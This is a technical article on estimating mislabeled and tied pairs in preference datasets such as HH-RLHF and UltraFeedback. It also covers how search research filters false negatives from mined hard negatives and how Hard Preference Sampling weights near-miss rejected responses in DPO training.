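GPT-4 also makes mistakes. If it were wrong at random on 10% of pairs, about 8% of the labels in the lowest group would be correct instead of 16.4%, so random mistakes would make that group look better than it is. Mistakes that GPT-4 shares with the reward models, such as a bias toward longer answers, would make it look worse. Wang and colleagues report 91% agreement between GPT-4 and people, close to the 93% among people, but they measured this on comparisons of their trained models' outputs, where the differences may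 have been easier to see.

The experiments with tenths are weaker evidence of mislabeling than they seem. The team chose the bottom tenths because their labels contradict what the ten models had learned. Even if every label recorded a sincere minority opinion, a new model trained on those labels would learn the opposite, and reversing them would help. HH-RLHF also mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, so a correct label of one kind can contradict a pattern learned from the other.

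When Wang and colleagues trained on the full dataset, ordinary reward models scored higher on the original validation labels than models trained with flipped or softened labels. The corrected models were steadier across three validation sets, including one that GPT-4 had labeled. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary models were fitting noise, but the corrected ones may also have moved toward GPT-4's preferences. When used in reinforcement learning, the corrected models made training more stable, and GPT-4 judged the resulting language models clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on helpful ones.

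The closer a pair is, the more accurate a model must be to detect a flipped label, and no amount of checking will remove this limit. In *ROPO*, which presents a method that alternates training with filtering, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) calculate how accurate a model must be to give a flipped label a higher loss than a correct one. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped at random, and 60% of people prefer the better response in a given pair. A model that has learned the noisy data perfectly will give a correct label a probability of 54% and a flipped one 46%, so a real model's predictions must be within 4 points of that ideal to separate them reliably. If only 52.5% of people prefer the better response, as with a score gap of 0.1, the predictions must be within 1 point. Liang and colleagues derive this for DPO, but a reward model's loss has the same form.

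### Judges from outside the dataset

Using an external reward model avoids some of the circularity. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five open preference datasets with a reward model called FsfairX. In four (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Labels in the fifth, a set of coding pairs, agreed with the reward model more often, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot. HelpSteer's score gaps clustered around zero, so many of the disagreements there probably involve close pairs.

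FsfairX is sometimes wrong too, so its 20–30% disagreement with the raters is not the share of wrong labels. If it picks the better response 85% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters', 70–80% agreement implies that 7–21% of labels are wrong. But FsfairX was trained on a mixture of preference datasets, so it may share some biases with the data it was checking.

Automatic tools for finding bad labels can give much higher figures. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The team describes the SHP result as severe corruption.

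The 39% may also be so high partly because HH-RLHF contains many acceptable rejected responses. The dataset has about 161,000 training pairs, but the analysis covers 321,600 samples, so the team apparently treated each response as a separate item. Judging responses one at a time means treating "rejected" as "bad", so the tool will flag a good response that lost to a slightly better one, even though the label on the pair is correct. The 39% is therefore not the share of pairs with reversed labels.

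Pan and colleagues' method uses the Cleanlab estimate to decide how much data to ignore during training. On HH-RLHF, it would exclude 39% of the responses, whether or not their pairs were mislabeled.

Adding noise on purpose offers a different kind of clue. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flips a growing share of labels at random, trains a reward model each time, and tracks how quickly its predictions for the winning response fall toward 50%. If a dataset starts with noise rate $e$ and the experimenter flips a further share $p$, the new rate $e'$ satisfies

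$$1 - 2e' = (1-2e)(1-2p)$$

A noisier dataset starts with less signal, so it should approach 50% sooner. HH-RLHF and the LMSYS data fell faster than the other datasets, which the paper takes as a sign of more existing noise in HH-RLHF. But the paper notes that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar responses. Predictions for these pairs begin near 50% even when every label is right, so the test can't distinguish mislabeled pairs from correctly labeled close pairs.

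### Where "20–40% of labels are noisy" comes from

Papers on preference training often say that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. The figure seems to come from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, who collected rates from earlier work. They define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. Their collection looks like this:

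| Who or what gave the preference | Data | Reported noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench questions | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench questions | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 22% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| AI judges | Anthropic's HH data | 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 21–27% |
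| Reward models | SHP | 26% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |
| Reward models | Answers from WebGPT | 35% |

Only one of the ten rows is about human labels. The others measure how often an AI judge or a reward model disagrees with a reference. If the reference is a set of human labels, disagreements caused by mistaken labels or by arbitrary choices between tied responses also count as model errors. The 26% for SHP describes the preferences a reward model would produce on that data, not the share of SHP's own labels that are wrong.

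The error rate we infer from the human row also depends on how accurate the reference labels are. If they were always right, the 19–37% disagreement would be the error rate. If they came from people who made mistakes just as often, the formula at the start of this section would give error rates of 11–25%. In either case, we wouldn't know how many of the disagreements involved ties.

Later papers have dropped these distinctions. Liang and colleagues cite seven works, including Gao's, for a noise rate of 20–40% "whether the annotators are humans or LLMs". Later in the paper they give the usual range as 20–30%, citing only Gao, and use it to explain why filtering out 20% or 30% of the data worked well in their experiments. They recommend filtering out 20%. A developer who copies that setting is relying on an average over other people's judges and datasets.

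The difference between 20% and 40% matters in practice. Gao and colleagues treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, corrupted them by controlled amounts, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter language model on the results. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the model before preference training by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but with completely random labels the trained model lost to that earlier model more often than it won. A dataset of only close pairs would probably be in the range where added noise lowers the win rate sharply, even if its raters were careful.

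### Equal and nearly equal scores in UltraFeedback

When an AI judge has scored every response, a developer can at least count the pairs with equal scores. Guo and colleagues find such ties in 17.0% of the 383,000 pairs that UltraFeedback's responses can form. In the widely used binarized version, which keeps one pair per prompt, the share is 12.1%. The "INFUSE" pair is one of these ties. In another, both responses give the same facts about the dancer Ninette de Valois and score 8.5, but the chosen one adds "Confidence: 95%".

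If a more careful judge could find a real difference in every tied pair, about half of their labels would be wrong, or 6% of the binarized dataset. If the responses really are equal, none of those labels is flipped, but the rejected response in every tied pair (12.1% of the dataset) is a false negative in the strict sense.

Close pairs are much more common than exact ties. About half of the binarized pairs have a gap below 1.0, and Pang and colleagues find a similar share in a smaller set of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. They also count 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a gap below 0.5, which is 12.1% of the 61,000 pairs and the same share as Guo and colleagues' exact ties. The two shares probably match because nearly all the scores move in half-point steps. If so, a filter that drops gaps below 0.5 removes almost only exact ties, and in roughly 38% of the dataset the two scores are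 a single step apart.

A one-step gap between two scores is meaningful only if the judge is consistent enough. Gao and colleagues model an imperfect scorer by adding random, normally distributed error to each response's true score. If that error has a standard deviation of half a point, the error in the gap between two responses' scores has a standard deviation of 0.71. A true gap of 0.5 would then be reversed 24% of the time, and a true gap of 2 only 0.2% of the time. The half-point error is only an illustration, but a developer can measure the judge's actual error by having it score a few hundred responses several times. Repeated scoring will not reveal a bias that recurs each time, such as a preference for stated confidence, so someone has to read the pairs to find it.

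### An audit of 200 close pairs

Unlike the estimates above, an audit can separate flips from ties. It requires three judgments on each of 200 close pairs and 100 other pairs for comparison, or 900 judgments in total.

1. Score the dataset with a reward model or AI judge that had no part in labeling it. Call a pair close if the two scores differ by less than a fixed threshold in either direction, so that the sample can include pairs whose rejected response scores higher.
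2. Draw 200 close pairs at random, and another 100 from the rest of the dataset for comparison.
3. Hide the original label, the scores and the names of the models that wrote the responses. Shuffle the order of the two responses separately for each rater.
4. Have three people judge each of the 300 pairs independently. Let them answer that A is better, B is better, both are equally good or both are equally bad. Also ask whether each response would be acceptable on its own.
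5. Before looking at the results, decide how to combine the answers. A simple rule is to accept any verdict that two raters share, counting both kinds of tie as one verdict, and to report pairs with no majority separately.

Suppose the 200 close pairs come out like this:

| Verdict of at least two raters | Pairs | Share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is better | 124 | 62% | 7 points |
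| Rejected response is better | 16 | 8% | 4 points |
| Tie | 44 | 22% | 6 points |
| No majority | 16 | 8% | 4 points |

The noise rate among close pairs is 8%. The share of false negatives in the strict sense is 30%, because it includes the ties. The 95% margin of error for a share $p$ measured on $n$ pairs is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

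The true share of strict false negatives is therefore probably between 24% and 36%. Halving the width of this range would take 800 pairs. The answers about acceptability give the count of false negatives under the looser definition.

The margin accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the auditors. If each auditor is wrong with probability $e$ and has to pick a winner, a majority of three is wrong with probability $3e^2 - 2e^3$. That is under 1% when $e$ is 5%, but 7% when $e$ is 16%. The simple estimate suggests that InstructGPT's labelers are wrong about 16% of the time. Auditors with that error rate would report about 7% flips in a dataset with none, so the 8% in the example would be little evidence of mislabeling. Including some pairs with a known answer, such as pairs where someone planted a subtle error in one response, would show how reliable the auditors are.

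The closest pairs would take too many raters to settle. If 52.5% of people prefer one response, distinguishing that from an even split would take about 1,500 raters. For training purposes such a pair is a tie, and the tie options let raters mark it as one instead of guessing.

The estimated noise rate for the whole dataset is the average of the two samples' rates, weighted by the share of the data each sample represents. If close pairs make up half the dataset and 8% of them are flipped, they contribute 4 percentage points to the overall rate. If the auditors find no flips among the 100 clear pairs, the true rate there could still be as high as 3%, which would add another 1.5 points.

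*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate the noise rate. A fixed percentage is a poor way to choose the sample size, because the margin of error depends on the number of pairs relabeled. In UltraFeedback, 5% is about 3,000 pairs, enough to measure a 30% noise rate to within 1.6 percentage points. In a dataset of 2,000 pairs, 5% is only 100 pairs, and the margin for the same rate grows to nine points.

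A stronger model makes larger samples affordable, and comparing its labels with the 200 human verdicts can show whether it is good enough. If the model agrees with those verdicts about as often as one auditor agrees with the other two, it can label a few thousand more close pairs. It should come from a different family than the judge that produced the original labels, or it may make the same mistakes.

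## Mining hard negatives without picking good answers: the evidence from search

A developer can audit existing pairs for false negatives, or try to avoid them when choosing the rejected responses by picking answers that look good but are worse. Developers of search models face the same task and have measured how often it goes wrong.

### How a search model learns from negatives

Most of this research concerns dense retrievers, search models that turn the query and every passage into vectors and score each passage by how closely its vector matches the query's. A training example has a query, a positive passage that answers it, and one or more negatives. Training minimizes this loss:

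$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{s(q,p_j^-)}}$$

Here $s(q,p)$ is the score of passage $p$ for query $q$, $p^+$ is the positive passage, and the $p_j^-$ are the negatives. With a single negative, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big(s(q,p^+)-s(q,p^-)\big)$, which is also the Bradley–Terry loss for training a reward model.

Training pushes down each negative's score in proportion to its share of the denominator, so it pushes hardest on the highest-scoring negatives, which are also the most likely to be mislabeled. Suppose the positive scores 5, a hard negative scores 4 and a random passage scores 0. The hard negative's share is 27% and the random passage's is 0.5%, so the model learns almost nothing from the random one. If the hard negative is actually a better answer than the positive and scores 5.5, its share rises to 62%.

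The negatives that take the least compute to obtain are the positives of other queries in the same training batch, which are effectively random. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports the gains from harder negatives on MS MARCO, a dataset of questions from Bing's search logs. MRR@10 averages, across queries, 1 divided by the rank of the first passage labeled relevant, counting 0 if none is in the top ten. It was 0.261 with random negatives, 0.299 with negatives from the keyword-matching method BM25, and 0.330 with the hardest negatives, which the model itself retrieved repeatedly during training.

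### Why the top unlabeled passages are often relevant

MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages but an average of only 1.1 labeled positives per question. For each question, assessors saw a few passages from an existing search system and marked the relevant ones. Every other passage counts as a negative by default, although nobody checked it. Hard-negative mining then selects the unlabeled passages most similar to the question, and the unlabeled answers are among them.

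Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, read the top-retrieved unlabeled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and found that about 70% were positive or highly relevant. For a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked passage explains that kilo means a thousand and mega a million, and converts 0.005 megahertz to 5 kilohertz. Hard-negative mining would have labeled this passage a negative even though it answers the question.

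The figure comes from 100 questions, so its margin of error is at most about nine percentage points. It is often quoted without the words "or highly relevant". Wischounig and colleagues, for example, give it as the share of such passages that are actually positives. It also covers only the passages that one model ranked highest, and the share is lower further down the ranking.

To remove the false negatives, Qu and colleagues used a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the question and passage together. They kept a passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they checked a selection of these negatives and of passages scoring above 0.9, the cross-encoder had classified more than 90% of them correctly.

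| Negatives in training | MRR@10 on MS MARCO |
|---|---|
| Random only | 0.333 |
| Random plus unfiltered hard negatives | 0.260 |
| Random plus filtered hard negatives | 0.364 |

Without the filter, training on hard negatives produced a much worse model than training on random ones. The benefit of filtering is probably larger than the table shows, because the test questions have equally sparse labels. A model loses points when it ranks an unlabeled correct answer above the labeled one.

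Unfiltered hard negatives can also help. In *SimANS*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Bing data, using pages that users clicked as positives. Recall in the top five results was 39.5% with random negatives and 57.1% with the top-ranked unlabeled pages. In *WebFAQ 2.0*, Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026) mined negatives for 1.25 million questions from websites' FAQ pages in 20 languages. But training on the four top-ranked negatives per question gave worse results overall than training on random ones. Many FAQ pages answer the same common questions, which may explain why so many of the mined negatives were false. A developer can't assume that harder negatives will help without checking how many of them are good answers.

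### Relabeling with an AI judge

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, looked for false negatives in seven retrieval datasets with about 680,000 training examples. GPT-4o-mini read each query with its positive and up to 25 negatives. They prompted it to label a negative relevant only if the passage contained all the necessary parts of the answer, and then to say whether that negative was better than, equal to or worse than the positive. GPT-4o, a stronger and more expensive model, repeated the task on every example in which GPT-4o-mini had labelled at least one negative relevant.

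| Dataset | Training examples | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 81% | 67% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 13% | 6% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 55% | 33% |
| FEVER | 29,096 | 27% | 12% |
| SciDocsRR | 12,655 | 16% | 3% |
| FiQA-2018 | 5,500 | 66% | 33% |

The task in the seventh dataset, ArguAna, is to find counterarguments instead of answers, so the team left it unchanged. The percentages come from the counts in the team's table. For MS MARCO, those counts are 326,301 of 485,823 examples, or 67%, but the paper's text gives the share as up to 56%.

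Both figures give the share of examples with at least one false negative. Most of the negatives in those examples are still correct. Of the affected examples, 58% had one false negative and 19% had two. An MS MARCO example has 25 negatives on average, so roughly 4–7% of the individual passages were false negatives. This is compatible with the 70% that Qu and colleagues found, because they looked only at the top of the ranking and also counted passages that were merely highly relevant.

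Three people independently judged 670 of the query–negative pairs without seeing the models' verdicts. Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.320 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.390 for GPT-4o. This agreement is modest and similar to that among people rating HelpSteer2's responses, although the tasks and scales differ. All 670 pairs came from examples in which the judge had found a false negative, so the human labels don't measure how many false negatives the judge missed in other examples.

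The team's examples of flagged passages resemble the cases behind a "rejected" label:

- A query asks when the top professional ice hockey league was established. One labeled positive gives 1997, the year one of the league's teams was established, and the supposed negative gives the correct year, 1917. This is the counterpart of a flipped label.
- A query asks for the meaning of yin and yang, and the positive and the negative both explain it correctly. This is a tie.
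- A query asks which of two named magazines is about food, and the judge accepted a passage about a third magazine. Here the original label was right and the judge was wrong.

Thakur and colleagues then trained search models on the same data, treated in three ways: removing every example that contained a false negative, removing only the false negatives, or turning the false negatives into extra positives. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks relevant passages nearer the top of its first ten results. E5 has 110 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion.

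| Treatment | E5, all 16 test sets | E5, 7 unfamiliar test sets | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
| Remove whole examples | 0.506 | 0.423 | – | – |
| Remove only false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

Relabeling the false negatives as positives gave the best average for both models. Removing them did little for E5 and slightly hurt Qwen2.5-7B. The extra positives seem to have mattered more than keeping good passages out of the negatives. If the main problem had been that training pushed good passages down, removal should have produced most of the gain. Results on a second benchmark, AIR-Bench, fit this reading. Relabeling raised E5 from 0.368 to 0.386 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.348 to 0.365, while removal raised E5 to 0.374 and left Qwen2.5-7B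 unchanged.

Removal had a much weaker effect here than in *RocketQA*. The most likely reason is the share of false negatives, which was around one in 20 here and probably far higher among unfiltered top-ranked passages. The differences are also small enough for chance to matter. Nearly half of E5's gain from relabeling comes from one test set, Robust04, where its score rose from 0.442 to 0.497, and on several others its score fell.

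Removing whole examples discarded 52% of the training data, including two thirds of MS MARCO, but lowered E5's score by only 0.002. The discarded examples had contributed almost nothing in their original form, but relabeling them instead of removing them produced the best model.

### How good the judge has to be

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the GPT judges with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and splits the task differently. The judge first copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, or reports that there is none. It then ranks these snippets by how well they answer it. A negative whose snippet ranks above the positive's becomes a positive. One that contains an answer but ranks lower is dropped, and one with no answer stays a negative.

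The middle group consists of near misses. For a query about normal numbers for glaucoma, the positive gives normal eye pressure as 12 to 21, and two of the negatives give it as 10 to 21. Neither negative is a useful example of a wrong answer, and the judge's ranking of them would be close to arbitrary.

E5 scored 0.521 after this treatment, compared with 0.515 after Thakur and colleagues' relabeling and 0.508 with no treatment. The last two scores are identical to those Thakur and colleagues published, so part of the lead may come from differences in how the two teams trained their models. Choi and colleagues also report a score for relabeling alone, but on all 16 test sets it equals Thakur and colleagues' score for removing the false negatives that GPT-4o-mini found. This looks like a copying error, so *ARHN*'s comparison of relabeling with removal is not reliable.

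The comparison of judges doesn't depend on those figures. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the trained model scored 0.501, worse than a model trained on the original data. Qwen3-8B relabeled 31% of the negatives as positives and dropped another 39%, whereas Qwen3-32B relabeled 16% and dropped 22%. Yet on 500 pairs, the smaller judge agreed with human labels only slightly less, with a kappa of 0.312 compared with 0.373. A kappa measured on a few hundred pairs may therefore not reveal whether a judge is good enough, so it is worth training a small model on relabeled data before using the judge on the whole dataset.

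### Rules based on the positive's score

A judge has to read every candidate, so many developers rely on the scores that the mining model has already computed. The simplest rule is to skip the top of the ranking. *Piccolo2* (2024), a report on a Chinese and English embedding model, describes drawing 15 negatives at random from ranks 50 to 100, because higher-ranked ones usually hurt performance. Rank is a crude guide, though, because one query may have 80 good answers in the collection and another only one.

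A fixed score limit has a similar weakness. A limit of 0.75 removes a candidate that scores 0.78 when the query's positive scores 0.80. For a harder query whose positive scores only 0.50, the same limit keeps a candidate at 0.55, even though the mining model scores that candidate higher than the known answer.

*NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) compares each candidate's score with that of the positive for the same query. One version of the rule keeps a candidate as a negative only if it scores below the positive by at least a fixed margin. The other keeps it only if it scores below a set percentage of the positive's score, and 95% worked best in the paper's tests. At 95%, the cutoffs for the two queries above would be 0.76 and 0.475, so both doubtful candidates would be removed.

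The 95% cutoff has become a common default. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) uses it to train models that search images of document pages, and the documentation for Sentence Transformers, a popular open-source library, recommends the equivalent setting. When Choi and colleagues applied the cutoff to Thakur and colleagues' data, E5 scored 0.511. This matches the score from removing false negatives with GPT-4o, at a fraction of the cost, but is lower than the score from relabeling them.

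The model that does the mining also matters. With the 95% rule, Moreira and colleagues got their best results from negatives chosen by two embedding models with over 7 billion parameters. Negatives from BM25 gave worse results than random ones.

Zhou and colleagues take a different approach in *SimANS*. They sample negatives from the top 100 candidates with a probability that depends on how close each one's score is to the positive's:

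$$p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-a\,\big(s(q,d_i) - s(q,d^+) - b\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $d_i$ is a candidate and $d^+$ is a positive. The constant $a$ controls how quickly the probability falls away from the peak, and $b$ moves the peak above or below the positive's score. Sampling this way avoids both very easy candidates and those that score far above the positive. It raised MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 0.395 to 0.409 and recall on the Bing data from 57.1% to 59.1%.

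The best setting on Natural Questions was $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, which makes a candidate most likely to be chosen when its score equals the positive's. The 95% rule would always discard that candidate. Zhou and colleagues argue that such candidates are informative and fairly safe, because their gradients are large on average but vary less than those from the top ten candidates. But high variance is only an indirect sign of a false negative, and they did not read the passages to check. The 95% rule is more cautious when nobody has checked how many candidates scoring close to the positive are good answers.

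Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing negatives by their similarity to the positive passage instead of by their score for the query. This version had an MRR@10 of 0.401, worse than the standard version, probably because a passage that closely resembles a correct answer is often correct too.

All these rules assume that a false negative has a high score, which is only partly true. Thakur and colleagues had six cross-encoders rank the negatives in each example and pick as many from the top as GPT-4o had flagged. The best cross-encoder found 88% of the flagged passages in SciDocsRR and 78% in FEVER, but only 64% in HotpotQA and 53% in FiQA-2018. In *RRRA*, Kim (2025) tries to close this gap by training a small extra module to estimate whether each candidate is a false negative. Using the module only to choose negatives raised the share of Natural Questions queries with a correct top result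 from 59.7% with *SimANS* to 63.3%, but the gain on TriviaQA was only 0.2 points.

A developer can also use cross-encoder scores as training targets instead of labeling passages as negative. In the *WebFAQ 2.0* experiments, discarding negatives with very high or very low scores narrowed the performance gap with random negatives but did not close it. Training the model to reproduce the cross-encoder's score difference between the positive and each negative did better in most languages other than English. A passage as good as the positive gets a target difference of zero, so the model isn't trained to score it lower.

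### What carries over to preference pairs

The main difference is that a mined passage is labeled negative because nobody looked at it, while a rejected response is labeled negative because it lost a comparison. The closest counterpart to a rejected response in MS MARCO would be a passage that assessors saw and passed over, but the dataset doesn't identify those passages.

Losing a comparison is good evidence that a response is worse when the two responses clearly differ in quality, but almost no evidence when they are so close that a single vote is nearly a coin flip. Even a correct vote means only that the other response was better, whereas relevance in search is closer to an absolute judgment. The 70% in *RocketQA* is therefore analogous to the share of rejected responses that are acceptable, which is the loose sense of a false negative. It doesn't estimate how many preference labels are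 flipped.

There is also less need to look for hard negatives in preference data than in search. A random passage from a collection of 8.8 million is almost always unrelated to the query, so a search model learns little from it. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and often the same model wrote them, so an ordinary rejected response is already fairly hard. The results from search don't settle whether training should penalize the closest rejected responses most.

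The treatments used in search don't fully transfer to preference data either. A search example can lose one of its 25 negatives and still be useful, or a false negative can be relabeled as a second positive. A preference pair has only one rejected response, so removing it removes the pair, and labeling both responses good leaves nothing to compare. Having more candidates per prompt partly solves this. In UltraFeedback, for example, a developer can pick a different response as the rejected one if the runner-up is as good as the winner.

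The 95% cutoff doesn't carry over to reward model scores, though comparing each candidate with the known good answer does. Adding 10 to all of a reward model's scores leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. But if the chosen response scores 2, the cutoff is 1.9, and if the same response scores 12, the cutoff is 11.4, so the required gap grows from 0.1 to 0.6. If the chosen response scores −2, the cutoff is −1.9, which is higher than the chosen response's own score. Sentence Transformers avoids this by subtracting 5% of the score's absolute value, but the cutoff still depends on where zero is. On a ten-point scale with half-point steps, a chosen response rated 8 has a cutoff of 7.6, so the rule would exclude ties but keep every response rated 7.5 or lower.

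A fixed margin works better for preference data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 0.5 requires that at least 62% of raters would prefer the chosen response, a margin of 1 requires 73%, and a margin of 2 requires 88%. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the other candidates score 1.9, 0.8 and −3.0. With a margin of 1, the developer would skip the candidate at 1.9 because it is probably nearly as good as the chosen response, and use the one at 0.8 as the rejected response. That one is still much harder to tell from the chosen response than the one at −3.0. The scores should come from a reward model that wasn't used to pick the chosen response, and someone should read a sample of the responses selected for rejection, because a good answer can get a low score.

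## Penalizing the closest rejected responses most

A minimum margin keeps the closest candidates from becoming rejected responses, whereas Hard Preference Sampling (HPS) penalizes them most. Zou, Lin and colleagues, who presented HPS at ICML 2025, reason that a model that can distinguish the best response from the closest alternative will easily distinguish it from the rest.

The main concern behind HPS is harmful content. In the paper's example, one reply to a prompt is harmless, another contains a little malicious content, and a third gives illegal instructions. Training on the full ranking teaches the model to prefer the slightly malicious reply to the illegal one, although neither is acceptable. HPS instead treats one response per prompt as the winner and all others as rejected.

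### How HPS works

1. Generate many responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. Zou and colleagues generate 100.
2. Treat the best response as the winner and all the others as rejected.
3. Give each rejected response a weight that grows with its score.
4. Draw one rejected response at random according to those weights, and train the model to prefer the winner to it.

Before the random draw, the loss for one prompt is

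$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{r_\theta(y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(y_1)} + N\sum_{i=2}^{n} q_i\,e^{r_\theta(y_i)}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma\,\hat r(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=2}^{n} e^{\gamma\,\hat r(y_j)}}$$

Here $y_1$ is the winner, $y_2$ to $y_n$ are the rejected responses, and $N = n-1$ is their number. $r_\theta(y)$ is DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log\rho(y)$, and $\hat r(y)$ is the reward model's score. The weights $q_i$ add up to 1, and $\gamma$ controls how much more weight higher-scoring responses get. At $\gamma = 0$ the weights are equal, and the loss is the same as the one for search models in the previous section.

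Drawing a single response saves a lot of computing. Training took 64.4 hours with HPS, compared with 168.4 with a loss that learns the full ranking and 62.8 with ordinary pairs.

Suppose the winner scores 2.0 and three rejected responses score 1.9, 1.0 and 0. The table shows how often HPS would draw each rejected response and how likely a rater would be to prefer it to the winner under the Bradley–Terry model.

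| $\gamma$ | Response at 1.9 | Response at 1.0 | Response at 0 | Chance that a rater prefers the drawn response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 12% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 29% |
| 1 | 64% | 26% | 10% | 39% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 47% |

Zou and colleagues raise $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training, adjusting it after every 20% of the run. The model therefore starts with the easiest rejected responses and finishes with the hardest. In this example, 99% of draws at the end of training are the near miss, which raters would prefer to the winner 47.5% of the time.

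The effect of $\gamma$ depends on the reward model's scale. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the weights as doubling $\gamma$, so a developer who changes reward models can't simply keep the old setting.

The factor $N$ could also make HPS keep pushing hard against near misses at margins where ordinary DPO has eased off. If $N$ stays in the loss when HPS draws a single response, as the formula implies, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m - \log N)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin between the winner and the drawn response. With 99 rejected responses, $\log N$ is 4.6. DPO pushes the two responses apart with 50% of its maximum force at a margin of 0 and 12% at a margin of 2, where HPS would still apply 93%.

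### What the theorem guarantees

As $\gamma$ grows without limit, Zou and colleagues show, the loss approaches one in which only the hardest rejected response counts. If the number of rejected responses also grows without limit, the model that minimizes the loss solves

$$\max_\theta\Big(r_\theta(y_1) - \max_{j \ge 2} r_\theta(y_j)\Big)$$

It makes the gap between the winner and the closest rejected response as large as possible. This makes sense if that response is worse than the winner, but if the two are equally good, the gap should be zero and the theorem guarantees the wrong result.

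The proof also treats two different scores as interchangeable. The reward model's scores determine the weights, but the gap in the theorem uses the implicit rewards of the model being trained. If the hardest rejected response differs between the two scores, a very large $\gamma$ selects the one that is hardest under the reward model's scores.

Both results closely match earlier ones in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020), which studies models that learn to place similar images or texts close together. The paper starts from two principles, that a negative example should truly belong to a different class from the target and that the most useful negatives are those the model currently places close to the target.

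As in search, the hardest candidates are also the most likely to be false negatives. Robinson and colleagues therefore estimate the expected contribution of false negatives to the loss, using an assumed share of same-class examples and a few known positives, and subtract it. They say the correction is only approximate and its errors do more damage as the negatives get harder, so the user has to choose how hard to make them.

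HPS adopts the emphasis on hard examples but has no such correction. Adapting the correction to preference data would require estimating how often a rejected response is as good as the chosen one, which can be done by auditing close pairs. It would also require several known good responses to each prompt, which are harder to get.

### Why 100 candidates make the problem worse

Generating more responses improves the best one but also brings the second best closer to it. If quality is normally distributed, the best of five responses is on average 0.67 standard deviations better than the second best. With 100 responses, the average gap is 0.36 standard deviations.

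Suppose the standard deviation of the reward model's errors is half that of true quality. With five candidates, the second-ranked response is then actually better than the top-ranked one about 23% of the time. With 100 candidates, this rises to about 33%. Toward the end of training, HPS gives the largest weight to this second-ranked response.

These figures assume that the reward model's errors are independent. If it overrates all long answers, for example, several of them may fill the top places, and a shorter answer that deserved to win may rank just below them.

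### Results on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with several losses. They scored the results with a reward model other than the one used in training, and asked 20 people to rate responses to 30 prompts, 15 from each dataset.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with HPS |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin, HH-RLHF | 0.349 | 2.723 |
| Reward score, HH-RLHF | 0.431 | 0.430 |
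| Implicit margin, PKU-SafeRLHF | −5.441 | −5.359 |
| Reward score, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.417 | 0.407 |
| Human rating out of 5, both datasets | 3.82 | 3.93 |

The margins in the table leave out the factor $\beta$, which was 0.1. A margin of 0.349 means that training made the chosen response about 1.4 times as likely relative to the rejected one, and 2.723 means about 15 times. This is a large change, but HPS is designed to increase the margin, and the reward score for the model's own responses did not improve. The chosen response can even become less likely while the margin widens, which is called likelihood displacement.

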